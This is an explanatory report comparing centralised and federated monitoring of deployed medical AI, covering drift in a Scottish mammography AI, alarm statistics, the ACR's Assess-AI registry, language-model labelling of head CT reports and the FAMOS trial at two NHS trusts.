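# Centralised and federated monitoring of deployed medical AI

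## What monitoring deployed medical AI involves, and where the data can sit

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating and move urgent cases up a queue. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, count 1,016 AI-enabled devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list by March 2025. A typical device contains a fixed model. The developer trains it on past patients, a regulator clears it, and from then on a given input keeps producing the same output. But patients, scanners, laboratory methods and diagnostic rules change, so a model that did well at clearance can do badly a few years later with no change to its code.

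Post-deployment monitoring is the routine checking of how well a medical AI model performs once it is in use. It needs records of what the model received, what it produced and, if possible, what the patient turned out to have. Under centralised monitoring, hospitals send case-level records to one body, which computes the performance measures. Under federated monitoring, each hospital computes the measures on its own records and sends only the results to a coordinator. Under local-only monitoring, each hospital checks its own AI and shares nothing.

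### A software update that tripled a recall rate

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator, cites a case from breast screening. The AI gives each woman's set of mammograms a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers ran it retrospectively on 55,916 screens from one Scottish programme. At the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recommended recalling 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%, so the vendor used a sample of local screens to set a higher threshold.

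Under the new threshold, the AI's monthly recall rate stayed between 8.3% and 13.2%, then jumped to between 23.8% and 38.6%, on a different date for each of four mammography machines. The image file headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The AI itself had not changed. The upgrades explain the jumps much better than a change in the women attending, which would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time.

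The human readers coped. The first reader of each scan recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women a month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it. Once the AI had a separate threshold for each software version, its recall rate came down to 13.0% on screens outside the calibration sample, and it flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found there. (The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, attributes a recall rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade. That figure belongs to the vendor's preset threshold.)

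### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, and it may or may not harm performance. Write X for everything the model receives about a patient and y for the true outcome. P(X) then describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) how common the outcome is, and P(y | X) how likely the outcome is for a patient with a given input. Rotalinti and colleagues compare an earlier block of data (1) with a later one (2) and distinguish:

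- Covariate drift, P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X). The inputs change. The Scottish upgrade belongs here, because it altered the images that reached the AI.
- Target drift, P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y). The outcome becomes more or less common, as pneumonia did during the COVID-19 pandemic, or hospitals change how they code it.
- Concept drift, P₁(y | X) ≠ P₂(y | X). The same input comes to mean something different, for instance because a new guideline moves the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes.

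Guan and colleagues also require P(y | X) to stay fixed in pure covariate drift and P(X | y) to stay fixed in pure target drift, which they call label shift. In label shift, sick patients look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them.

As an example of the second condition, suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, and a fixed model correctly gives a certain patient a 30% risk. If the share with sepsis doubles to 20%, the odds of sepsis rise from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, a factor of 2.25, and that factor applies to every patient. The same patient's true risk is now about 49%, but the model still outputs 30%. It ranks patients as well as before, but its probabilities are too low. Guan and colleagues describe roughly this pattern in seven models of acute kidney injury followed over nine years. Ranking stayed stable while the probabilities drifted away from the observed rates.

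The example also shows that the categories overlap, since the change in P(y) also changed P(y | X). Rotalinti and colleagues note that COVID-19 vaccination could have caused target drift and concept drift together. They also note that a fall in accuracy does not by itself identify concept drift, because the other kinds of drift can cause the same fall. In the mammography case, a given pattern of pixels may carry a different probability of cancer after the upgrade, and under Guan and colleagues' stricter definition that would no longer be pure covariate drift.

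### What a hospital can watch without knowing the diagnosis

The most reliable check compares the AI's output with the truth. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers to take that truth from a pathology result or the patient's final outcome, and otherwise accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. Reliable results are scarce and take time to arrive. In a programme that screens women every three years, a cancer that everyone missed may not be found for three years. Screening found 450 cancers among the 55,916 Scottish screens, and at that rate a hospital reading 400 screens a month would find about three cancers a month.

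Many monitoring schemes therefore use a surrogate label, a stand-in for the true diagnosis. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* describe one method, in which a language model reads the radiologist's report and extracts a yes or no for the finding in question. A label produced this way repeats the radiologist's mistakes. In the Scottish data, 138 women in the test set had a cancer that was found between screening rounds, after the readers had decided not to recall them. The AI would have recalled 47 of these women. Scoring it against the readers' decisions would count those 47 correct recalls as errors.

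A hospital can monitor a model's inputs even when it has no labels. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, runs a model that predicts hospital admission from 48 features. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's input monitoring detected a shift in one of them, the blood test LDH. Clalit then re-ran the model at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. The shift was real but apparently did little harm, though the paper acknowledges that a similar shift in a more important feature could have affected the final score.

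Outputs are as easy to watch. The tripled recall rate was an output, and seeing it took no cancer diagnoses.

Hospitals can also track how often clinicians agree with the AI. The Royal College of Radiologists says that a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% over two audits, for example, should prompt a review of the affected cases. Comparing AI results with reports by hand was fairly common among the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, but ten participants were not yet monitoring at all, largely because their AI projects were at an early stage.

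Agreement between clinicians and the AI is hard to interpret. It rises if clinicians start deferring to the AI, whether or not that is justified. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) saw agreement rise at one of two UK hospital trusts but could not tell whether clinicians were relying on the AI appropriately or too much. Agreement can also stay level while both clinicians and the AI get worse. In *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), William Lotter's team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute examined seven settings, including machine version and X-ray exposure. The settings affected both AI and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, so the steadiness of the Scottish readers may not be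 typical.

Sensitivity and calibration cannot be measured without labels. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the AI flags, and calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so both need y. A fixed model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so if P(y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the distributions of inputs and outputs stay the same too, and no amount of unlabelled data will reveal the change. Labels would reveal it. If the change comes from a new diagnostic rule, clinicians who have adopted the rule might also reveal it by starting to disagree with the AI.

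### From a change to an alarm

Each of these signals needs a reference, or baseline, which is the earlier data or performance level with which new data is compared. For unlabelled data, Guan and colleagues write the rule as δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε, meaning that the monitor raises an alarm if the distance δ between the reference distribution and the current one exceeds a limit ε. For labelled data, the monitor raises an alarm when a measure such as accuracy falls more than a set margin below its value on the validation data.

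Chance alone sometimes pushes a figure over the limit. The false alarm rate is the probability that a test signals when nothing has changed. Detection power is the probability that it signals when a change of a given size has happened. For a fixed amount of data, a limit that is harder to cross lowers both.

Suppose an AI normally recalls 12% of women and a hospital tests for a rise, accepting a 5% false alarm rate. With 400 screens, the test will detect a true rise to 15% only a little more than half the time. With 50 screens, it will detect that rise less than one time in five, but it will nearly always detect a tripling to 36%. Small hospitals can therefore catch a gross failure on their own but will tend to miss a modest one.

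Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated monthly on fresh data, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). One remedy is a CUSUM, a control chart that adds up small deviations case by case and signals when the sum crosses a limit. The analyst sets this limit for the whole run. Luis and colleagues, for example, simulated 5,000 runs of a stable AI for each finding and chose the limit that about one run in twenty would cross.

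### Location, test and reference

Monitoring deployed medical AI involves three choices. The first is where the records sit. The second is whether to run a pooled test, which looks at all hospitals' cases together, or a site test, which looks at one hospital's cases. The third is where the reference comes from, which could be the hospital's own past, the whole network's figures or the developer's validation data.

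The choice between a site test and a pooled test matters even within one screening programme. If one of four equally busy machines gets the upgrade and its recall rate rises from 12% to 36%, the pooled rate rises from 12% to 18%. A site test on that machine has to detect a tripling, while a pooled test has to detect a rise of only half but has four times the data.

Papers often use one word for all of this. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) compares a scheme it calls "centralized" with four multi-centre schemes, all of which detect drift better. The centralised scheme runs a pooled test against a global reference. The other four test each site separately, using a reference from the global data, the site's own evaluation data, the site's first batch of live data, or a blend that adapts over time. All five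 were simulated on the same collection of breast scans, and a central body holding every record could run any of them. The comparison therefore concerns tests and references, and gives no reason to prefer keeping records in hospitals.

Central registries already test AI at individual sites. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a report that shows each facility its own rate of agreement between AI and radiology reports and compares it with the national rate, using a 95% confidence interval.

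Hospitals can also run pooled tests without pooling their records, because many measures are built from sums. If each hospital sends the number of women its AI recalled and the number it screened, the coordinator can total each count and divide recalls by screenings to get exactly the rate that the pooled records would have given. The same method extends to regression. Her, Malenfant and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks*, tested this in Sentinel, the US network that monitors the safety of approved medical products. Three health-data partners with 5,452 bariatric surgery patients between them sent only summary figures, such as sums of squares and cross-products, and the estimates matched an analysis of the combined records to about eleven decimal places.

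Measures that depend on ranking patients across sites are harder to calculate, because rankings from separate sites can't be added together. The partners calculated one such measure, the area under the curve, by grouping their predictions into small bins before sharing them. They got 0.6591, compared with 0.6592 from the pooled records.

Sites in a network can share even less. In *Federated Epidemic Surveillance* (Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder, 2023), each site tested its own counts for a surge and shared only the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no surge. In an idealised simulation with evenly sized sites, the best method of combining the p-values had almost the same power as a test on the pooled counts.

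| Arrangement | Where case-level records sit | Site test | Pooled test | References available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | Each hospital | Yes, such as the audits that the Royal College of Radiologists recommends | No | The hospital's own past; vendor or published figures |
| Federated | Each hospital; only results leave | Yes, as Luis and colleagues ran | Yes, by the method of Her and colleagues | The same, plus network figures built from shared results |
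| Centralised | One central body | Yes, as the American College of Radiology runs | Yes, directly on the records | The same, plus any figure computed from the pooled records |

The sums in a pooled test over a federated network are meaningful only if every hospital counts the same things in the same way. Sentinel's partners first convert their data to a common format so that one program can run at all of them. In the regression trial, each partner also had to build a matching dataset and run the software on its own machines. After that, the whole analysis took less than 20 minutes.

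## The case for pooling records in one registry

Advocates of centralised monitoring point to the work that Sentinel's partners had to do before their twenty-minute analysis. Many hospitals have no staff to do this work, so a scheme that depends on it will tend to recruit large, well-staffed hospitals. If hospitals send their records to one body instead, that body can build the system once, label every case by the same method and show each hospital how it compares with the rest of the country. It also has enough cases to study failures that a single hospital would rarely see.

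### A proposal from 2020

*A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues, 2020) made an early and detailed argument for pooling records. Five employees of Philips, which sells hospitals the software for storing and reading scans, wrote the paper. It begins with the problem of getting labels. Experts can produce good labels by re-reading old scans, but few hospitals can pay for that every month. Software could already extract findings from written reports, but researchers considered the resulting labels inferior.

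The proposed solution was to collect better labels while the radiologist dictated. When describing an aneurysm, for example, the radiologist would give a voice command that linked the phrase in the report to the spot on the image, and software would turn the pair into a label. Each hospital would remove identifiers from its images and labels and send both to a cloud system. That system would compare the labels with the AI's output and warn the hospital and the developer if performance fell. A failure at one hospital could then serve as a warning to the others.

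Benjamin and colleagues also explained why they would not leave the data in the hospitals and use federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sharing records. Each site would need standardised labels and formats, people to curate its data and its own computers. They thought this would be hard even for major academic centres and probably impractical for small community hospitals, whose data a model needs if it is to work everywhere. The objection is weaker for federated monitoring, because counting agreements takes far less computing than training a model, but sites would still need common labels and formats.

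Some had suggested that an "honest broker", such as a professional society, should hold the records. Benjamin and colleagues preferred the company that already supplied the hospital's imaging software, since the contracts and connections were in place. Their employer stood to gain from that choice, and a supplier may also sell some of the AI it would be judging.

They acknowledged that the labels were imperfect but expected the volume of data to make up for much of this. A missing link might mean that the scan was normal, or only that the radiologist didn't think the finding worth linking. Radiologists also disagree with one another, and the final diagnosis is often elsewhere in the patient's record. More data averages out random errors, but it cannot remove a mistake that most radiologists make. If radiologists tend to overlook small, old bleeds, collecting a million reports won't correct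 that.

The paper proposed a design that had not been trialled. The registry that followed four years later kept the paper's central idea but changed the host, the labelling method and the data sent.

### One scan's path through Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched its registry, Assess-AI, in November 2024. ACR promised each facility a record of how its AI performs over time and a comparison with other sites that use the same or similar products (*American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*).

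Suppose a patient has a head CT in an emergency department. The hospital's AI flags a possible brain haemorrhage. The radiologist looks at the scan, sees the flag, and reports no bleed.

The hospital runs a program called ACR Connect, either on its own server or in a private cloud. An Assess-AI application on Connect collects four kinds of data about the scan: image metadata (which scanner, protocol and software version), the AI's result, the patient's demographics, and the text of the radiologist's report. The images themselves are not on the list, whereas the 2020 proposal would have sent them. The application helps to remove identifying details, and staff can preview the data before it leaves. The only protected health information that the registry requires is the date of the study, according to the American College of Radiology, which leaves each site responsible for checking that the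 rest has gone. (What report text can still give away is a matter for the privacy section.)

At the ACR, software first converts the outputs of different vendors' AI to a common format. It then sends the report to a commercial language model through an Amazon service, with a short question about whether the radiologist reports a brain haemorrhage. The service does not let Amazon or the model's developer use the text. The model returns "negative". The ACR calls this answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The AI's result was positive, so the registry records the scan as discordant.

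Each month the registry updates every facility's concordance rate, the share of scans on which the AI and the report agree. A facility can compare its rate with the national rate for the same AI product and use, and with facilities similar in region, type, trauma level and urban or rural setting, but it cannot see another organisation's figures.

If discordant cases accumulate, the facility can download the list and match the coded records to its own patients. Only the facility can do this matching, which takes place behind its own firewall. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes an application that then shows a reviewer the images, the report and the AI's output side by side. The reviewer decides why the report and the output differ and can send the verdict back to the registry. Two of the three authors work for the ACR and the third is an officer of its informatics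 commission. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a scanner upgrade that lowers the concordance rate for one AI model, which a facility could trace by filtering its results by software version. This is a general form of the Scottish mammography problem.

Connect can also run analyses inside the hospital and return only the results, so the ACR could have built a federated registry on the same software. It chose instead to label and analyse the reports centrally.

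### What it costs and who has joined

Christoph Wald, who chaired the ACR's informatics commission, told Health Imaging that the Assess-AI registry exists so that practices don't each have to "reinvent the wheel" (*ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*). Fees range from $1,500 for a practice with up to five imaging locations and five radiologists to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each, which is modest for an organisation that runs scanners. Newcomers to the ACR's registries pay a one-off $500 on top, and Connect is free. According to the ACR's *Interest Form*, organisations that enrol in ARCH-AI, its recognition programme for good AI practice, pay nothing for their first year of Assess-AI and must take part in it to gain recognition.

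Joining the registry spares a hospital the labelling, statistics and benchmarking. Besides paying the fee, though, the hospital must connect its image archive, reporting system and each AI product to Connect, and then check that de-identification works. Coombs and colleagues expect most of the staff time to be needed at the start and around events such as scanner upgrades. Hospitals that already send data to the ACR's older registries, such as those for radiation dose and lung cancer screening, have a head start.

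ACR (2026) names twelve supported uses:

- in the head and neck: intracranial haemorrhage, large vessel occlusion (a blocked brain artery), brain mass effect, obstructive hydrocephalus and cervical spine fracture;
- in the chest and abdomen: pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) and misplaced tubes;
- elsewhere: bone age and breast density.

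The list includes breast density but not breast cancer detection, so it would not cover an AI like the Scottish one. It would also exclude any model that predicts sepsis or kidney injury from blood tests, since this is a radiology registry. Further uses are ready, but no site has yet requested them, according to ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*.

Few facilities had joined Assess-AI by the end of 2025. ACR's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) counts 24, while more than 2,500 had Connect, the software needed to take part. That is about one in a hundred. The report also counts 29 organisations in ARCH-AI. Since ARCH-AI recognition requires Assess-AI, the two counts must measure different things, perhaps enrolment in one case and data submission in the other. The members include some of the largest healthcare organisations in the country. The claim that a central registry will reach the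 small hospitals that a federation would leave out is still unproven.

At this size, the national benchmark includes few facilities for each use. If each of the 24 facilities ran three of the supported uses, the average use would have six facilities, and those six might have bought from several vendors. A hospital comparing itself with "the nation" on that use would have at most five others to compare with, and almost none if they were split further by region or trauma level.

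The Assess-AI registry could become many times larger if the ACR's new accreditation programme came to require it, as ARCH-AI does. The ACR announced the programme, for radiology facilities that use AI, in December 2026. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) describes it as the first in the world. It will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, and will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027, as Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. The ACR's existing accreditation schemes cover more than 38,000 entities.

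The ACR's publications on Assess-AI cover the registry's design, uses and membership. So far they appear to include no concordance rates and no account of the registry catching a failing model.

Other groups also want to evaluate AI at scale. ICT&Health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026) describes a consortium whose members care for nearly 20 million patients a year and plan to develop shared methods for evaluating diagnostic AI. However, they could use the same methods without pooling their records.

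### What large collections of head scans show

There are no results from the registry, so the best evidence for its method comes from researchers who used language models to check commercial haemorrhage detectors on large sets of past head CTs. These were one-off evaluations, and none used data from a running national registry.

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) used 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices. A detector made by the company Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them, and radiologists reviewed a random 200 cases in detail. The odds that a flag was a false alarm were about seven times higher on scans from Philips machines. A hospital with only one make of scanner could not have found this, however many patients it scanned, because it would have had nothing to compare. The estimate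 comes from a small sample and may well shrink in a larger one, but the argument for collecting data from varied scanners does not depend on the exact figure.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers the best support for using a single labelling method. The team used 29,766 head CTs performed at 14 hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025, of which Viz.ai's detector had flagged 1,469. Nine language models read the conclusion of each radiologist's report and answered whether it described an acute bleed. Eight were open models run on the team's own machines, and the ninth was a private installation of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

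The models varied widely in accuracy. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where most of the models disagreed with the detector, and excluded 236 (14%) as too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the remaining 1,490, the smallest model did no better than chance and the two best reached an area under the curve of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores understate the models' accuracy because the sample consists largely of disagreements. Some of the errors occurred because the prompt did not say that scalp bruising doesn't count, and several models reported scalp swelling as a brain haemorrhage.

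Flanders and colleagues then scored the same detector on the same full set of scans four times, each time with a different labeller. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no better than chance. The detector scored 0.522 against GPT-4o alone and 0.571 against a vote of all nine models, a statistically significant difference.

If 14 hospitals each chose their own language model, some of the differences between their scores would come from the choice of model. A central registry avoids this by using the same model and prompt for every hospital, but a change to either could shift every hospital's rate in the same month. The ACR says it tests its prompts and keeps monitoring the models' performance. The Flanders team's setup suggests that a network of hospitals could also agree to run one open model with one prompt, but the network would have to keep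 every copy the same.

*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a conference abstract by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, has the advantage of a large sample. They used GPT-4o to extract the presence, type, age, size and position of any bleed from a year of head CT reports, 52,719 in all. After they removed uncertain and post-operative cases, 48,208 scans remained, 3,136 of them with a bleed. The AI found 81.5% of the bleeds and correctly classed as negative 97.4% of the scans without one.

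| Group of bleeds | Share the AI found |
|---|---|
| All | 81.5% |
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |

Sensitivity had been 93.6% at clearance. A hospital with a hundred bleeds a year would struggle to tell a sensitivity of 67% from one of 87% in its few chronic cases, but the comparison is easy with 3,136 bleeds.

The overall figure is less certain than the sample size suggests, because bleeds are rare and the labels are imperfect. GPT-4o had a specificity of 97% on 100 test reports, meaning that it wrongly identified a finding in about 3% of the reports that did not contain one. If its false-positive rate on the full set was only 1%, it would have wrongly labelled about 450 reports as describing bleeds, and nearly all of these would have been counted as misses by the AI. Without them, the AI's sensitivity would be about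 95%, slightly above the clearance figure. The differences between groups may be more reliable, though some of the chronic "misses" may come from reports that mention an old, healed bleed, which are easy to misread.

Labelling errors affect a registry's absolute figures much more than its comparisons between hospitals. If the same labelling model makes the same mistakes on every hospital's reports, all the rates move together and an unusual hospital still stands out. The exception is a hospital whose radiologists write in a way that the model misreads.

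Chavoshi and colleagues' data also show why concordance, the rate at which the AI and the report agree, is weak as a main measure. The AI agreed with the report on 96.4% of the 48,208 scans, but an AI that never flagged anything would have agreed on 93.5%. If the real AI's sensitivity had dropped from 81.5% to 70%, agreement would have fallen by less than one percentage point, to 95.6%. A facility that tracks only concordance could therefore miss a serious decline. It would do better to look separately at scans where the report describes a bleed, which the registry's case-level data allows.

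### When the radiologist has seen the AI's answer

Critics of this kind of monitoring object that agreement with a radiologist's report does not show that the AI is accurate, since the radiologist may have seen its output before writing the report. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge that their own data have this problem, because every radiologist had access to the detector's result when dictating.

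Suppose the AI misses ten bleeds that an unaided radiologist would have caught. Reassured by the absence of a flag, the radiologist catches only seven. Three patients go home with an unreported bleed, and the registry counts their cases as agreements between the AI and the radiologist, when they would otherwise have been disagreements.

The best evidence to hand suggests that radiologists reading head CTs are not easily swayed by AI. Savage and colleagues' *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024) compared radiologists' reading with and without Aidoc's detector on nearly 10,000 scans from 2021 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Sensitivity was 98.6% without the AI and 98.9% with it, a difference well within chance. Specificity was slightly lower with the AI, at 99.3% against 99.8%, a statistically significant difference. One possible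 explanation is that radiologists sometimes accepted the AI's false alarms. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* says that accuracy fell with the AI, but the study found no significant change in overall accuracy. The study covered only one centre and one product, and radiologists may rely on an AI more after working beside it for several more years.

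Errors in reports can also make the AI look worse than it is. Rohren and colleagues found that radiologists assisted by the AI had a sensitivity of 93.6% in the 200 reviewed cases, so they missed about one bleed in sixteen. According to Flanders and colleagues, those 200 cases came from scans that the AI had flagged. If so, the AI had flagged every bleed the radiologists missed, and a registry would have counted each one as a false alarm, as it would have counted the 47 correct recalls in the Scottish data.

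Defenders of the registry can reply that a reference standard for monitoring needs to be consistent more than it needs to be perfect. If radiologists' reports are wrong at a constant rate, a sudden drop in their concordance with the AI still means that something has changed. This reasoning works for a scanner upgrade, where the change is abrupt and radiologists' habits stay the same, but it works badly when radiologists slowly come to defer more to the AI, because that raises concordance.

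Reviewing discordant cases deals with part of the problem, since a reviewer who looks at the images can find that the AI was right and the report wrong. But when the AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the scan counts as an agreement and never reaches the reviewer. Finding these joint misses requires re-reading a large sample of agreed cases. If 5% of head CTs show a bleed and one in fifty of those bleeds is missed by both, reviewers would have to re-read about a thousand scans to find one. Spread over the 24 facilities that had joined by the end of 2025, that would be about 42 scans each.

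## The case for monitoring inside the hospital and sharing only results

Someone has to look at a scan again to find a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed, and hospitals in Assess-AI keep their scans. They also keep the pathology results, the emergency department's notes and each scanner's service history. Advocates of local monitoring cite this data first, then add that an AI's accuracy varies from hospital to hospital and that each hospital is responsible for its own patients.

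### One product, many accuracies

Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that performance depends on both the algorithm and the institution using it. They draw an analogy with the antibiogram, a table in which a hospital records which antibiotics still work against the bacteria found there. Doctors don't assume that another hospital's table applies to their own patients, and Awais and Rehman want radiologists to treat a vendor's accuracy figures with the same caution. Each hospital would keep a profile of every AI product it uses, with sensitivity, false alarms and alert volume broken down by scanner, protocol and patient group. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because laboratories measure resistance by a standard method, while the labels used to judge an AI may be late, subjective or wrong.

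Mammography provides good evidence for monitoring inside the hospital. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems by setting their recall thresholds on images from Philips machines and then applying them to images from GE machines. The systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers, and false positives fell by 39% to 78%. When thresholds set on GE images were applied to Philips ones, false positives rose by 63% for one system and more than fivefold for the other two. The women screened at the different sites were similar in age, breast density and cancer rate, so the machines are the likelier cause. This is a strong reason to set thresholds locally but a weaker reason to keep data apart, since the researchers could make the comparison only because they held images from both makers.

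In a simulation by Rafael-Palou and colleagues, testing each site separately detected drift better than testing the pooled data, with F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher. F1 penalises both missed drift and false alarms. A central registry can also test sites separately, so this advantage is not exclusive to monitoring inside the hospital.

In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advise hospitals to test a product on their own data before using it. If that isn't feasible, they advise a hospital to at least compare its scanners and patients with those in the developer's tests. They also recommend re-evaluating the product at least once a year and not assuming that a new version will work as well locally as the old one.

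Some local checks need the images themselves. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital whose software for measuring lung nodules had received an update. Staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans, and the two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. Assess-AI could not have run this comparison, because it doesn't collect images.

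Other checks require reading patients' notes. For an AI that looks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the Royal College of Radiologists suggests a trial period in which clinicians can't see the AI's results. Reviewers then calculate the "enhanced detection rate", which is the share of confirmed cases that the AI found but the radiologist's report missed. If there were 4 such cases out of 50, the rate would be 8%. Once the AI is live, the hospital can also read the emergency department's notes to see whether its doctors now recognise a collapsed lung before the radiology report arrives.

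### Who answers for the patient

The Royal College of Radiologists treats post-deployment monitoring as the deploying institution's job. It says each department should name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director, and local governance meetings should decide how often to audit and what result triggers action. Manufacturers keep their own legal duty to monitor their products after sale. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said the duty of care to the patient remains theirs, particularly while AI works under supervision. Some thought the vendor shared the responsibility.

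One of the Royal College of Radiologists' illustrative cases shows why local responsibility matters. An emergency department uses an AI to move abnormal head CTs up the reporting list. The AI is not approved for children, so it doesn't prioritise the scan of a child with a brain haemorrhage. The radiographer notices the abnormality but assumes that the AI will flag it, and the radiologist opens the scan several hours late. A registry that compares AI results with reports would probably not catch this, because the report is correct and the error is the radiographer's assumption about the software. The department fixes the problem locally by changing its reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list.

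Local control can extend to the alarm limits, and participants discussed who should set them at a March 2025 workshop held by the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) describes a proposal for each hospital to set its own, in line with an international risk-management standard that advises against universal limits. Another proposal was for two limits, a lower one that triggers closer monitoring and a higher one that triggers intervention.

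### The cost of working alone

Few advocates of local checking want hospitals to share nothing. Brady and colleagues expect building continuous monitoring in-house to cost too much for most institutions and suggest that joining a registry may be cheaper. Awais and Rehman reject what they call "AI isolationism" and count Assess-AI among the tools a hospital should use.

The Mayo Clinic shows what a large centre can do by itself. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe its team, which has been deploying home-built radiology algorithms since 2019, has released 17 of them, and has recently focused more on monitoring. Most hospitals have no such team. The interviewed radiologists complained that colleagues often failed to record AI errors because it was extra work. They also said that approval to share data with a vendor could be slow, which limited what the vendor could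 monitor. Small hospitals also see few cases of any one disease, which adds to the difficulty.

The Royal College of Radiologists' approach is to share audit findings across NHS networks. The College keeps a register of which hospitals use which AI, so a department with a problem can find others with the same product. When the interview study appeared in 2025, the register was voluntary and contained no performance data. A hospital that discovered a fault had to contact the others itself.

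Federated monitoring would automatically send every hospital's results to a common dashboard. Because patient records stay in the hospital, it should avoid most of the approvals needed to send them out, although results can also leak information about patients.

### A trial at two NHS trusts

The fullest published trial of the idea in hospitals is the FAMOS study by Luis and colleagues, which appeared in September 2026. FAMOS is a monitoring service made by Newton's Tree, a London company. Several of the study's authors work for the company, and its chief executive, Haris Shuaib, helped to design and supervise the study. The service monitored AI chest X-ray readers from Qure.ai and Annalise at two hospitals, which the paper calls site 1 and site 2. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, on a scheme in which companies test new products with the regulator, identifies the hospitals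 as Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. Its descriptions of the readers and results match Leeds to site 1 and Glasgow to site 2.

The trial simulated live use. Each site sampled adult chest X-rays from before September 2024 from its own archive, so that groups defined by age, sex, inpatient status, X-ray projection, season and image artefacts each had enough cases. The MHRA report gives a target of nearly 3,000 patients, but the sites processed 898 and 564 images. Both AI products ran on the hospitals' own networks, and only aggregated figures left each site. Results took 20 seconds on average to reach the dashboard.

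On the dashboard, a hospital sees every AI product on its own site and can open individual cases. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own product at every hospital that uses it. Regulators and NHS England would see combined trends across all products and sites. Newton's Tree, a private company, can see performance figures for every product and site, so this kind of federation still has a centre, but one that holds results instead of records.

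FAMOS monitored the quality of the input X-rays, the AI's findings, and how often human readers agreed with the AI. The study did not measure accuracy. Every X-ray in the sample came with a radiologist's report, so the team could have extracted surrogate labels inside each hospital, much as the ACR does centrally, but they chose to test a service that needs no labels. The vendors made no updates during the study, and the researchers didn't introduce a fault to see whether FAMOS would detect it.

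### Finding unusual X-rays

The input test began with an image model from Microsoft that converts each X-ray into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Images that look alike get similar embeddings. Luis and colleagues then used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to 27 components, which are combinations of the original numbers and capture 88% of the variation between images.

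Next the team measured how far each X-ray lay from the average one using Hotelling's T². This is roughly the image's distance from the average on each component, in standard deviations, squared and summed over the components. With 27 components, T² averages about 27 across the whole set. To set a limit, the team drew 1,000 random resamples of the images and found the T² that a tenth of the images in each resample exceeded. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of those 1,000 values, 53.3.

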